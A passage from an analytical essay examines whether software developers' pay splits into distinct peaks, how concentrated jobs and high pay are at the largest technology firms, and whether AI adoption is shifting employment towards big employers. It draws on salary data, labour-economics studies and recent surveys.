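| Direct local competitors | Supermarkets' IT departments | €50,000–75,000 |
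| All local employers | Adyen, well-funded start-ups | €75,000–125,000 |
| Employers across a region or the world | Uber, Amazon, trading firms | €125,000–250,000 or more |

Orosz drew on his hiring experience, hundreds of data points about pay, and conversations with dozens of recruiters and managers. His account explains why engineers with similar jobs in the same city can earn such different amounts. It doesn't show that pay has three peaks, because each of his ranges starts where the previous one ends, as they would if he had cut a smooth distribution into three.

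Gergely Orosz later used a much larger sample in *Trimodal Nature of Tech Compensation in the US, UK and India* (2025), which plotted 5,601 entry-level American offers from Levels.fyi, a website where engineers report their pay. The offers had one peak at $100,000 to $110,000 and another at $170,000 to $180,000. He then labelled the employers by hand as large technology companies, top start-ups and hedge funds, or other employers. When he plotted only the offers from other employers, the shape changed drastically, and the median offer was $105,000.

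This is the best published evidence that developers' pay has two peaks. It also counts against Orosz's claim that there are three, at least for entry-level jobs, because the tiers overlap and produce only two peaks. The tiers are more distinct among senior engineers. In India, the combined data look like a single distribution until he separates employers by where they are headquartered.

Some of the tier labels are debatable. In comments published by The Pragmatic Engineer, readers objected that the software company HubSpot was in the lowest tier even though it recruits from the same pool as the technology giants. Moving a company to another tier changes the gap between tiers but doesn't affect the two peaks in the unsorted data. The main weakness of that data is that it covers only those who chose to report.

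### How pay data can hide or create a peak

Suppose 90 per cent of entry-level engineers earn an average of $105,000 and the other 10 per cent average $180,000, with a standard deviation of $25,000 in each group. The averages are three standard deviations apart, which is too close for such a small group to form its own peak. But if the better-paid engineers are four times as likely to report their pay, they make up 31 per cent of the sample, and a second peak appears. Engineers at large technology companies may well be more eager to use Levels.fyi, where they can compare offers from those companies. We don't know how much more eager, so the second peak in Orosz's chart could be real or a result of the way the site gathers its data.

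Official statistics avoid this problem by surveying employers. The 2022 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2025 figures come from the bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, except for the 25th and 75th percentiles, which come from Wagedex, a website that republishes the bureau's data.

| Percentile of software developers | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
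|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $71,280 | $82,460 | Up 16% |
| 25th | $96,790 | $105,210 | Up 9% |
| Median | $127,260 | $135,980 | Up 7% |
| 75th | $161,480 | $171,980 | Up 7% |
| 90th | $198,100 | $214,670 | Up 8% |

The gaps between percentiles give a rough idea of how developers' pay is distributed. In 2025, each $10,000 band between the 10th and 25th percentiles contained about 6.6 per cent of developers on average. This share rose to 8.1 per cent between the 25th percentile and the median, then fell to 6.9 per cent between the median and the 75th percentile and 3.5 per cent between the 75th and 90th. A single peak would produce this pattern, but a second peak could still exist above $215,000 or be too narrow for five percentiles to reveal.

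These figures leave out stock and most bonuses, so they can hide an upper peak. In Orosz's Dutch example, a typical senior engineer at Uber received a salary of about €115,000, a bonus of €20,000 and €50,000 a year in stock. On salary alone, that engineer would fall in the middle tier. American hedge funds pay their engineers in cash, but much of it comes as an annual bonus, which official figures also miss.

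Stock makes pay harder to measure because share prices change. Orosz gives the example of two $350,000 packages, one at the chipmaker Nvidia that rose to $510,000 and one at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix that fell to $231,000. A peak that is clear when employers make their offers could be much flatter a year later. Shares in private companies are even harder to value because employees usually can't sell them until the company is listed or arranges a buyback.

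Some surveys top-code pay, meaning they record any amount above a ceiling as the ceiling itself. This can create a false second peak at the ceiling. A chart that leaves out everyone above its limit can hide a real peak. Gray and Taylor's chart stops at $240,000. Some large law firms raised starting pay to $235,000 in June 2026, and another $10,000 rise would push the upper peak off the chart unless NALP extended its range, as it has done before.

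Other sources avoid some of these faults but can't show the shape of the pay distribution. Gergely Orosz explains in *Compensation at Publicly Traded Tech Companies* (2023) that listed American companies have to disclose their employees' median total compensation. That figure includes stock and doesn't rely on employees volunteering their pay, but it covers all staff, so Amazon's includes warehouse workers. Data USA puts the Gini coefficient for wages in 2024 at 0.308 among developers and 0.474 among all American workers, where 0 means that everyone earns the same and 1 means that one person earns everything. Developers' wages are therefore relatively equal, but a distribution with two peaks can have a low Gini coefficient if the peaks are close together.

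### Technology giants and AI laboratories

Gaps in developers' pay look much larger in comparisons between employers than in official figures. In 2025 The Economist put median pay at over $400,000 at leading AI laboratories and hedge funds, close to $300,000 at technology giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and around $180,000 for experienced developers at most other companies. The Straits Times reprinted The Economist's article as *Superstar coders are raking it in. Others, not so much* (2025). The lowest figure matches Orosz's median for senior engineers outside the top tiers, so the two sets of figures may not be independent.

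AlgeriaTech's *The AI Premium Is Real* gives median total compensation for individual employers, drawing on Levels.fyi:

| Employer | Median total compensation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $555,000 |
| Anthropic | $472,000 |
| Google | $288,000 |
| Microsoft | $215,000 |
| Mid-sized companies and start-ups | $134,000–175,000 |

Pay at AI laboratories rises with seniority. eFinancialCareers' *The highest paid entry-level engineers in the world*, which summarises Levels.fyi's annual report, puts average pay at Anthropic at $540,000 for mid-level engineers and $746,000 for senior ones. Engineering managers at OpenAI average $1.3 million. Trading firms pay new engineers more than AI laboratories do, with averages of $400,000 at Hudson River Trading and $350,000 at Jane Street, against $300,000 at OpenAI.

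These medians don't show whether pay has two peaks, because that depends on how many engineers each employer has and how widely their pay varies. Microsoft's median lies between those of ordinary companies and Google, so its engineers may fill part of the gap, and start-ups may fill more of it. Fortune reported in March 2026, citing Levels.fyi figures, that venture-backed start-ups offered a median base salary of $200,000 and that some new graduates received offers above $300,000. AI laboratories pay far more, but they employ few people and their pay varies widely, so they are more likely to lengthen the top tail than to form a peak.

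### Has the gap grown since 2022?

In law, the gap has narrowed slightly. The main large-firm salary rose from $215,000 for the class of 2022 to $225,000 for the class of 2025, while the median for all graduates rose from $85,000 to $100,000. The large-firm salary therefore fell from 2.5 times the median to 2.25 times. These figures predate the increases to $235,000 in June 2026, which could reverse part of the change.

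Developers' base pay has also become a little more equal in the official figures. The 90th percentile was 2.8 times the 10th in 2022 and 2.6 times in 2025. American consumer prices rose by about 10 per cent between the two surveys. After inflation, pay rose by about 5 per cent at the 10th percentile but fell by about 3 per cent at the median and by between 1 and 2 per cent at the 90th, so the top gained slightly on the middle.

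The Sling's *Microsoft Says AI Has Boosted Worker Productivity. Their Pay Doesn't Reflect It* found a similar pattern between 2022 and 2024 for computer programmers, whom the government counts separately from software developers. Programmers' real median wage fell by 5.9 per cent and their 90th-percentile wage by 4.1 per cent. At large technology companies, software engineers' real median total compensation fell by 2.2 per cent, while engineering managers' rose by 2.6 per cent, according to Levels.fyi. Real salaries in Microsoft's visa applications for foreign workers have also stagnated in the 2020s.

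These figures are evidence against the idea that high-paid developers as a group are pulling ahead. They are less informative about the very top, because someone at the 90th percentile earns far less than a typical engineer at OpenAI. The visa data also exclude stock, and the Levels.fyi figures miss any rise in the value of shares after employers grant them. The Sling suggests that employers may be using monopsony power to keep the gains from AI, but high inflation and the slump in hiring after 2022 could also have reduced real pay.

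Engineers who specialise in AI have done better. Carta's *AI Engineer Salaries Up 8.8 Percent in Just Six Months* (2025) reports that the upper end of their salary range at start-ups worth less than $100 million rose by 8.8 per cent in half a year, while the average start-up salary rose by less than 2 per cent. For *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, Orosz (2026) spoke to more than 50 hiring managers, engineers and engineering leaders. Many candidates complained of the lowest offers in years, but those going into AI engineering or AI companies did not. Interviews can't measure how many people are in each group, and Carta's figures cover companies far smaller than the technology giants.

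## Are jobs and high pay concentrated in a few large firms?

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Nvidia probably employ between a tenth and a fifth of American software developers. So most knowledge workers today work elsewhere, even in software, where these companies are strongest. The six may already employ most of the best-paid developers, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

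### How many developers work at the technology giants?

Alphabet had 198,933 employees at the end of June 2026, according to Business Insider figures cited by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Microsoft had about 223,000 full-time employees on the same date, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026). Meta (2026) reported 75,472, including about 8,000 people affected by job cuts in May, most of whom were due to be removed from the count by the end of September.

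The figures for the other three companies are rougher. Apple has about 165,000 staff, including shop workers, and Nvidia has about 40,000. Amazon employs more than 1.5 million people, mostly in warehouses and delivery. About 350,000 of them had corporate jobs in late 2025, before a round of cuts.

| Company | Staff worldwide |
|---|---|
| Amazon (corporate jobs only) | 350,000 |
| Microsoft | 223,000 |
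| Alphabet | 199,000 |
| Apple | 165,000 |
| Meta (after the May cuts) | 67,000 |
| Nvidia | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,044,000 |

American employers had 1,687,890 software developers on their payrolls in May 2025, according to Wagedex. Roughly 4.35 million jobs are in occupations that involve a lot of programming, including software development.

Dividing the companies' total by either number would be misleading, because the total includes salespeople, accountants and staff abroad. Microsoft gives the most detail about its workforce. Of its 223,000 employees, 77,000 (35 per cent) work in product research and development, 89,000 in operations such as customer support, consulting and data centres, 43,000 in sales and marketing, and 14,000 in administration. About 121,000 (54 per cent) are in the US.

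The table applies those proportions to all six companies, then tries two more generous assumptions.

| Assumption | Product development staff in the US | As a share of software developers | As a share of programming jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as Microsoft | 196,000 | 12% | 4.5% |
| Half of staff develop products, two-thirds of them in the US | 348,000 | 21% | 8% |
| All staff are programmers in the US | 1,044,000 | 62% | 24% |

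The bottom row is an upper limit because it counts every employee of the six companies as an American programmer, including Apple's shop assistants and Google's salespeople in Dublin. Even on that count, the six companies would have less than a quarter of programming jobs.

The other two rows could be too high or too low. They count designers and product managers among product development staff, which inflates the share of software developers, but they leave out contractors and programmers in other departments, which lowers it. Microsoft may also base a larger proportion of its product developers in the US than of its other staff. If all 77,000 worked there, they would equal 4.6 per cent of American software developers, compared with 2.5 per cent if the proportion in the US is the same as for the rest of the company.

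Even if we counted six more companies of the same average size, more than half of developers would still work elsewhere, and most other technology companies are smaller than that.

The six companies account for an even smaller share of knowledge work as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 11.1 million jobs in management and 10.5 million in business and financial operations. The companies' worldwide staff, again excluding Amazon's warehouse and delivery workers, equals less than 5 per cent of that combined total.

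### Do the giants employ the best-paid developers?

Headcounts can't rule out the narrower claim that well-paid jobs are concentrated in a few large firms. The best-paid tenth of American software developers is about 169,000 people, and the six companies may have 196,000 to 348,000 product development staff in the country, enough to include all of them.

If the companies employ 200,000 American developers and half of them are in the top tenth of all American developers by total compensation, they make up 59 per cent of that tenth. If only a quarter are, they make up 30 per cent. Median pay at Google is high enough that half of its developers could plausibly be in the top tenth, but Microsoft pays much less, and hedge funds, AI laboratories and well-funded start-ups compete for the same people.

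Answering this question would require payroll records that link each worker to an employer and include stock as well as salary. The US Census Bureau has records that link workers to employers. Researchers have used such records to study how pay differs between firms in general, but the Bureau's confidentiality rules stop them from publishing results for named companies.

### Well-paid people increasingly work together

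*Firming Up Inequality* (Song, Price, Guvenen and colleagues, 2019) used American social security records to show that about two-thirds of the growth in earnings inequality from 1978 to 2013 came from differences between firms. The remaining third came from widening gaps between people at the same firm.

A firm can have high average pay because it pays a premium or because it employs people who would earn a lot anywhere. Economists distinguish the two by following workers who change jobs. If people typically gain 20 per cent when they move from firm A to firm B, and lose about as much when they move from B to A, firm B probably pays a premium. The method assumes that a firm raises everyone's pay by the same percentage, which is doubtful at a company that employs both engineers and cleaners.

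With those estimates, the variance of average pay between firms has three parts:

Var(W) + Var(P) + 2 × Cov(W, P)

W is what a firm's workers would earn on average at an ordinary firm, and P is the firm pay premium. Var(W) grows when high earners work more with each other and less with low earners, which economists call segregation. Var(P) grows when premiums differ more between firms. The covariance of W and P grows when high earners move to the firms that pay the largest premiums, which economists call sorting.

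Suppose that at an ordinary firm, two people would each earn $80,000 and two others $120,000. One firm pays $10,000 more than an ordinary firm and another pays $10,000 less. If each firm employs one person of each kind, the four salaries are $70,000, $90,000, $110,000 and $130,000. If the better-paying firm instead employs both high earners, two people earn $130,000 and two earn $70,000. The gap between the firms' average pay grows from $20,000 to $60,000, even though the workers' skills and the firms' premiums are unchanged. Half of the increase in the variance between firms comes from segregation (high earners working together) and half from sorting (high earners working at the better-paying firm).

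Song and colleagues found that sorting and segregation explained the growing pay differences between firms in roughly equal parts. High-wage workers became more likely to work at high-paying firms (sorting) and to work with each other (segregation). The variance of firms' pay premiums, the extra a firm pays compared with what other firms would pay the same worker, did not rise. So pay could become more divided between employers even if no large technology firm raised its premium.

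The real division is much less complete than in the example, where pay within each firm becomes equal. Song and colleagues found that inequality within firms also rose, and that two-thirds of that rise occurred at firms with more than 10,000 employees. A job at a very large company therefore does not guarantee high pay.

### A tenth of industries

Haltiwanger, Hyatt and Spletzer (2022), in *Industries, Mega Firms, and Increasing Inequality*, looked at which industries the diverging firms belong to. They used payroll records from 1996 to 2018 for 18 states with about 44 per cent of American employment. Their sample contains 758 million worker-years (a worker-year is one person's earnings in one year). It covers people aged 20 to 60 at private firms with at least 20 employees, and leaves out anyone who earned less than about 13 weeks' full-time pay at the minimum wage.

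The variance of log earnings rose from 0.794 in 1996–2002 to 0.915 in 2012–2018. Differences between industries account for 62 per cent of the rise, differences between firms in the same industry for 23 per cent, and differences within firms for 15 per cent.

Thirty of the 301 industries account for 98 per cent of the growth in pay differences between industries, although they have only 39 per cent of the jobs. Of these 30, 19 pay well, including 11 high-tech industries, and 11 pay badly, including restaurants, grocery stores and home health care. The table shows the five largest contributors listed in NBER's *Shifting Employment and Earnings, and US Earnings Inequality* (2022), with the study's logarithms converted into multiples of average pay.

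| Industry | Pay relative to average, 1996–2002 | Pay relative to average, 2012–2018 | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other information services | 1.57 | 3.15 | Up 0.3 points |
| Software publishers | 2.50 | 3.01 | Up 0.2 points |
| Computer systems design | 1.93 | 1.95 | Up 0.9 points |
| Other general merchandise stores | 0.60 | 0.57 | Up 1.5 points |
| Restaurants | 0.48 | 0.47 | Up 2.0 points |

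Relative pay doubled in "other information services", an official category that included web search companies. It hardly changed in computer systems design, which includes custom programming and IT consulting and added far more jobs. The biggest pay rises in computing therefore went to a fairly small workforce. But if the claim were right, relative pay in the larger group would also have fallen as custom programming expanded, and it didn't.

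Rising relative pay explains 84 per cent of the nineteen high-paying industries' contribution to inequality, while growing employment explains 68 per cent of the contribution from the eleven low-paying industries. Over the whole sample, real annual earnings fell at each of the lowest 61 percentiles, which include the median, and rose by more than 10 per cent at each of the top 13. Because these are annual earnings, some of the fall could reflect fewer hours or weeks of work.

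This pattern closely resembles the predicted split, with many new low-paid jobs and a small group whose pay rose sharply. But most of the low-paid jobs were in restaurants, shops and care, so the pattern doesn't show that knowledge workers' pay divided. It also predates generative AI. Most pay inequality was still within firms in 2012–2018, at 58 per cent of the total variance, compared with 27 per cent for differences between industries.

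Which firm someone works for within an industry matters most for the highest earners. For the lowest 87 percentiles of earners, growing differences between firms in the same industry changed relative earnings by less than 2.5 per cent. Above that, the effect grew steadily, reaching 11 per cent at the 99th percentile. This gives some support to the idea that the best-paid jobs are becoming concentrated in particular firms, though it doesn't show how many firms that is.

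Haltiwanger and colleagues agree with Song and colleagues that sorting and segregation matter more than premiums, but only Haltiwanger and colleagues found large differences between industries. Missing data may explain the disagreement. In the social security records, the share of employment at firms with no industry code rose from 4 per cent in 1980–1986 to 24 per cent in 2007–2013, because firms that entered after 2002 had no code. Haltiwanger and colleagues checked their result against the government's occupational survey, where the same 30 industries explained about 96 per cent of the growth in pay differences between industries.

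*Rising Top, Falling Bottom* (2024), the published version of their study, also finds that industry pay premiums rose in the top industries and fell in the bottom ones. If so, a software company's high pay comes partly from its industry and partly from the people it hires.

### The pay advantage of large firms

Large American firms have long paid more than small ones, but Bloom, Guvenen and colleagues (2018) found in *The Disappearing Large-Firm Wage Premium* that this advantage has shrunk since the 1980s. The decline seems to count against an upper pay peak at large employers, though Haltiwanger and colleagues show why the average premium can mislead.

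A mega firm here is one with more than 10,000 employees. Among the 30 industries, mega firms' pay relative to small firms in the same industry rose in the high-paying industries and fell in the low-paying ones. National chains have replaced many independent shops and restaurants, so many employees of very large firms now work in retail and catering.

For example, suppose that large firms used to pay 30 per cent more than small ones in every industry, but now pay 10 per cent more in retail and 50 per cent more in technology. If three-quarters of large firms' employees work in retail and the rest in technology, the average pay advantage has fallen from 30 to 20 per cent, even though it has grown in technology.

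Mega firms' share of employment rose sharply in the 30 industries that account for most of the growth in inequality and fell slightly in the rest. The 30 include software publishing and computer systems design, so the trend in computing fits the claim, although the six technology giants still employ far fewer than half of developers.

### Why sales can concentrate more than jobs

A few firms can take most of an industry's sales without employing most of its workers. Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, explain this with a model in which a firm's labour share is:

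s = a/m + F/Y

Here a is the share of production costs that goes to workers, and m is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. F is the wage bill for work the firm has to do however much it sells, and Y is the firm's income after paying suppliers. Highly productive firms have a lower labour share because they can charge more above cost, which raises m, and because they sell more, which makes the fixed wage bill smaller relative to income.

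Suppose a is 0.6 and two firms each have a fixed wage bill of $1 million. The smaller firm has an income of $10 million and charges 20 per cent above cost, so 60 per cent of its income goes to workers. The larger firm has an income of $1 billion and charges 50 per cent above cost, so about 40 per cent of its income goes to workers.

The next table shows how an industry changes as a superstar firm grows. The superstar has a labour share of 40 per cent and pays each worker twice as much as the other firms do, all of which have a labour share of 60 per cent.

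| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Superstar's share of industry income | 20% | 60% |
| Superstar's share of industry wages | 14% | 50% |
| Superstar's share of industry jobs | 8% | 33% |
| Industry's labour share | 56% | 48% |

The superstar firm ends up with 60 per cent of the income but only a third of the jobs. Each firm's labour share is unchanged, but the industry's falls because business has moved to the firm that spends less of its income on workers.

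Autor, Dorn and their co-authors tested the theory with the American economic census from 1982 to 2012. Sales became more concentrated in the largest firms in all six sectors they studied, but employment concentration rose less. The labour share fell most in industries where sales concentration rose most, and most of the fall came from business moving between firms, as the theory predicts. Rising concentration can have other causes, such as mergers or weaker competition, and economists disagree about how much of the labour share's decline superstar firms explain.

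Software fits the theory well because a program is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Meta forecast revenue of $61 billion to $64 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That would be more than $800,000 per employee in three months, even using its headcount from before the May job cuts had taken full effect. A company with that much revenue per employee can afford very high pay, but it may employ too few people for their pay to form a visible second peak.

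## Does AI push jobs towards the largest employers?

There is little sign so far that AI is pushing jobs towards the largest employers in the United States. Large companies use AI more than small ones, and in the 2010s sales became more concentrated among the largest companies in the industries that invested most in AI. The link between AI investment and concentration has almost disappeared since 2019. In a study of what companies spend on generative AI, employment grew only at the heaviest spenders, which had 27 staff on average. AI specialists are the exception, because a growing share of those who change employers go to the top firms.

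The largest firms' shares of sales, jobs and AI specialists need to be measured separately. A superstar firm can make most of an industry's sales while employing a minority of the industry's workers, and a company can recruit AI specialists while cutting other jobs.

### Why size might matter

Some of the cost of introducing AI is the same however much a company then uses it. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) gives the examples of reorganising production, dealing with data security and training employees. Suppose this fixed cost is $1 million, and AI then saves 5 per cent of running costs. A company with running costs of $100 million a year saves $5 million in the first year. One with running costs of $10 million saves $500,000 a year and needs two years to break even. If the fixed cost falls to $100,000, both companies recover it within three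 months.

Large firms also collect more data. A bank with ten million past loans can train a better model of who will default than a bank with ten thousand. Large firms can also pay more for scarce specialists. An engineer who raises revenue by 0.1 per cent brings in about $60 million a quarter at Meta, but only $10,000 at a company with quarterly revenue of $10 million. And few companies can afford the computing power to develop leading models. According to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Alphabet projected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. That is roughly $900,000 per employee.

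Most companies rent models, though, often for a monthly fee per user, which a small firm can pay as easily as a large one. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which tracks purchases, finds that falling costs have made AI easier to adopt. Firooz and colleagues cite research by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, which found that cheaper computing favoured large firms with a lot of data, while better methods of processing raw data, including those behind language models, favoured smaller firms.

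Cheap AI tools can also lead small firms to hire programmers. Collie (2026), in *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, describes a 50-person data consultancy that had never employed a traditional software developer. It hired one in January 2026 and another in April, because a developer with AI could now do the work of three. This is an anecdote from someone with a commercial interest in AI, since Collie runs the consultancy, which sells AI services as a Microsoft partner. But many firms that couldn't justify hiring three developers can plausibly justify hiring one.

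### Which firms use AI?

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 to show that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one part of the business, and that these firms accounted for 32 per cent of all employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent used it. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 per cent, so the figures could be off if AI users were more or less willing to reply than other firms.

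The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with less than 20 per cent of firms with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

The gap looks far wider in job advertisements. Indeed Hiring Lab ranked American employers by how many jobs they advertised in 2025. Among the top 1 per cent of employers, 49.9 per cent mentioned AI in at least one advertisement, compared with 1.3 per cent of the bottom third. Almost 90 per cent of advertisements that mentioned AI came from 1 per cent of firms.

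Both sources exaggerate the advantage of large firms, because they count a firm as a user if AI turns up anywhere in it. Suppose every employee has a 1 per cent chance of using AI. A firm with five employees then has a 5 per cent chance of being a user, and a firm with 250 has a 92 per cent chance, even though their staff are equally likely to use it. The problem is worse with Indeed's figures, because Indeed ranks firms by the number of advertisements and then looks for a single mention of AI. Indeed also misses firms whose staff use AI but whose advertisements don't mention it.

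*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) makes a similar point about surveys and adds that the smallest firms use AI more than their size would suggest. In a November 2025 survey of American executives, the use of language models was about equally common in firms of every size except the largest. Firms with at least 250 employees already have 56 per cent of American jobs, so heavy use of AI there affects many workers even if no jobs move between firms. Whether jobs are moving depends on which firms grow after adopting AI.

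### Sales have stopped concentrating in AI-using industries

In 2024, Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson published the best-known study of the earlier period. They used CVs to measure how many of a firm's workers had AI skills, and found that sales and employment grew faster at firms that invested more in AI. According to Firooz and colleagues, this growth was concentrated among large firms, and sales within industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated between 2010 and 2018.

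Firooz and colleagues repeated the industry comparison using the share of job advertisements that list AI skills, then extended it to 2025. The table shows how much more each outcome rose in industries where that share grew by one standard deviation more than in others. The concentration index is the sum of firms' squared market shares, and the markup is the ratio of sales to production costs.

| Outcome | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
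|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | 8.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Concentration index | 30% | 0.6% |
| Markup | 5.3% | 4.2% |

The estimate of 0.1 points has a margin of error of just under 3 points, so an effect as large as the earlier one is very unlikely. But AI use has become harder to detect from job advertisements. A firm that built its own AI in 2015 had to recruit specialists, while one that subscribes to a chatbot in 2025 may not advertise for any. The effect may therefore have weakened less than it appears. The comparison also covers only firms listed on the stock market, which leaves out most small employers.

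To explain the change, Firooz and colleagues built a model in which each firm decides whether to pay the fixed cost of adopting AI. When AI gets better or cheaper, firms that already use it, mostly large ones, produce more cheaply and gain sales, so concentration rises. The same improvement also leads smaller firms to adopt AI and take sales back.

Suppose one large firm sells 50 units, ten small firms sell 5 each, and adopting AI raises a firm's sales by 20 per cent. If only the large firm adopts it, its share of the market rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent. That share falls to 52 per cent when half of the small firms adopt it too, and returns to 50 per cent when all of them have.

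In the full model, concentration peaks when about 15 per cent of firms use AI and then falls, even if firms can improve AI with their own data, which helps large firms most. Since about 18 per cent of American firms already use AI, Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as it spreads further. That forecast is fragile because the version of the model they fitted to American data has 15.2 per cent of firms using AI, almost exactly at the peak. Small changes in the assumptions could put the United States on either side of it.

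The model also assumes that many competing producers make AI from data and energy, without any workers. It therefore can't predict whether AI developers will become large employers, which matters for a claim about technology firms.

Markups kept rising with AI use after 2019, even though sales stopped becoming more concentrated. Higher markups leave workers with a smaller share of income, as in the superstar-firm model.

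### Do firms that adopt AI hire more people?

Firms that adopt AI usually grow faster than others, but AI may not be the reason. A start-up that has just raised money may hire 20 people and buy AI subscriptions in the same month. It would have hired them anyway, but in a simple comparison with firms that didn't buy AI, its growth would look like an effect of the subscriptions.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using firms' long-standing ties to universities. Suppose the bank State Street has always recruited heavily at Boston University, while its rival BNY Mellon recruits more at Wharton. If Boston University starts to produce more AI graduates, AI becomes cheaper to adopt for State Street than for BNY Mellon, regardless of either bank's prospects. If State Street then grows faster, that is better evidence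 that AI caused the difference, provided Boston University didn't improve in other ways that also helped the bank.

Using this method, Hampole and colleagues estimated that adopting AI increased firms' revenue, profits and employment between 2010 and 2023. They also looked at which jobs changed inside each firm. They identified AI developers from their CVs, used a language model to extract what each had built, and compared those applications with official descriptions of other workers' tasks. At JPMorgan, for instance, they matched a developer's work on credit-risk models to credit analysts' task of writing reports on lending risk.

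When the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do was one standard deviation higher, the occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 per cent over five years. The fall was smaller if AI affected only a few of the tasks, because workers could switch to the others. If the whole firm grows, that can offset the remaining job losses. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are analysts. If AI cuts analysts to 18 per cent of the staff but the firm grows to 1,150 people, it will have 207 analysts.

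Within firms, employment in highly paid jobs exposed to AI fell by about 3 per cent relative to the least exposed jobs. But these jobs were more common at firms that adopted AI and grew, so their share of employment across the economy rose slightly. Food preparation's share fell even though AI could do little of the work, because restaurants rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

Firms that adopted AI in this study were also larger and better-paying than others, so their growth shifted jobs towards larger, better-paying employers, as the claim predicts. But the study measures AI adoption by the developers a firm employs, so it misses small firms that rent a finished product. Its data also end just as generative AI was arriving.

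*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) studies generative AI at 21,559 American firms. It combines payment records from Ramp, which processes companies' card and bill payments, with staff numbers that Revelio Labs estimates from online professional profiles. A firm counts as an adopter once it spends at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Heavy adopters are the top third by spending per employee in those three months.

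| | Never adopted | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Median staff growth in the year before | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Estimated effect of adoption on employment | – | No clear change | Up 10.2% |

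The effect is an average over the first two years after adoption. Entry-level employment at heavy adopters rose slightly more, by 12 per cent.

Heavy adopters were already growing more than five times as fast as firms that never adopted AI, so Kharazian and colleagues compared them with firms that became heavy adopters later. This removes lasting differences between adopters and non-adopters, but a firm may still buy AI just as it is about to expand. They also checked 11 of the months before adoption, when there should have been no differences, and found differences in three for heavy adopters and none for light adopters. These earlier differences did not appear in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies, where employment at heavy adopters rose by about 13 per cent. The increase was not statistically significant in any other sector.

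Kharazian and Stevens also have a commercial interest, since they work at Ramp, whose business depends on companies' spending, as does Simon, who works at Revelio. Their paper advises young people to choose employers that use AI, which goes further than the evidence. Bonney and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern in the Census survey, where firms that built AI into more of their business functions tended to have falling employment, although only 2 per cent of AI-using firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

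If the Ramp result is right, it counts against the claim that AI pushes jobs towards the largest employers, since the hiring took place at small firms. But it involves few jobs. The heavy adopters employed about 44,000 of the roughly 2.5 million staff in the sample, so growth of 10.2 per cent would add about 4,500 jobs. Heavy adopters also paid better than the other firms, so some of the growth in well-paid work may be happening at firms much smaller than the technology giants.

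### Where AI specialists go

The study of AI specialists' moves between firms reconstructed careers from about 535 million employment records. It counts people in the United States, Europe and South-East Asia who left an AI-related job for another employer. In 2010, the tenth of firms that attracted the most specialists took 55.8 per cent of them, and by 2022 that share had risen to 73.0 per cent.

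AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring: the top tenth of firms took about 83 per cent of workers leaving other kinds of job throughout. Part of the rise may reflect the larger number of AI specialists changing jobs. In a year when few specialists move, most firms that hire any hire only one or two, so their totals can differ only slightly. As more people move, the differences between large and small employers show up.

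Some evidence also suggests that past success in hiring AI specialists helps a firm hire more of them. According to the study's estimates for the US, a firm that had attracted twice as many AI specialists as another in the past later attracted about 2.06 times as many new ones. For other workers, the figure was about 1.95. The difference is small, but it could build up over many years.

The leading firms in the American network in 2022 were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, which fits the claim well. But the top ten also included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, and the most central tenth of the network's 2,255 firms comprised over 200 firms. In a typical year, about 27 per cent of the firms in the most central tenth dropped out of it, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in the network for other workers.

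The study ends in 2022, before the race to hire people who can build large language models, and it leaves out people who enter AI straight from university or from another kind of job. It therefore supports the idea that large technology firms attract many experienced specialists, but it doesn't show what share of all AI jobs are at those firms.

### Layoffs at the technology giants

Large technology firms have been competing for specialists while cutting other staff. PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026) counted nearly 140,000 job cuts at American technology companies by late July, more than a third of all layoffs announced in the country. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) counted about 196,000 affected workers by late October, with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies making cuts.

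The totals are rough. The tracker Layoffs.fyi had counted only 123,305 layoffs worldwide by early September, according to the Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). That is lower than PYMNTS's July figure for the United States alone. Layoff counts also leave out new hires, so they don't show how far a company has shrunk. AI is only one of the causes. The Free Press Journal also mentions cost control and cuts to correct for technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic.

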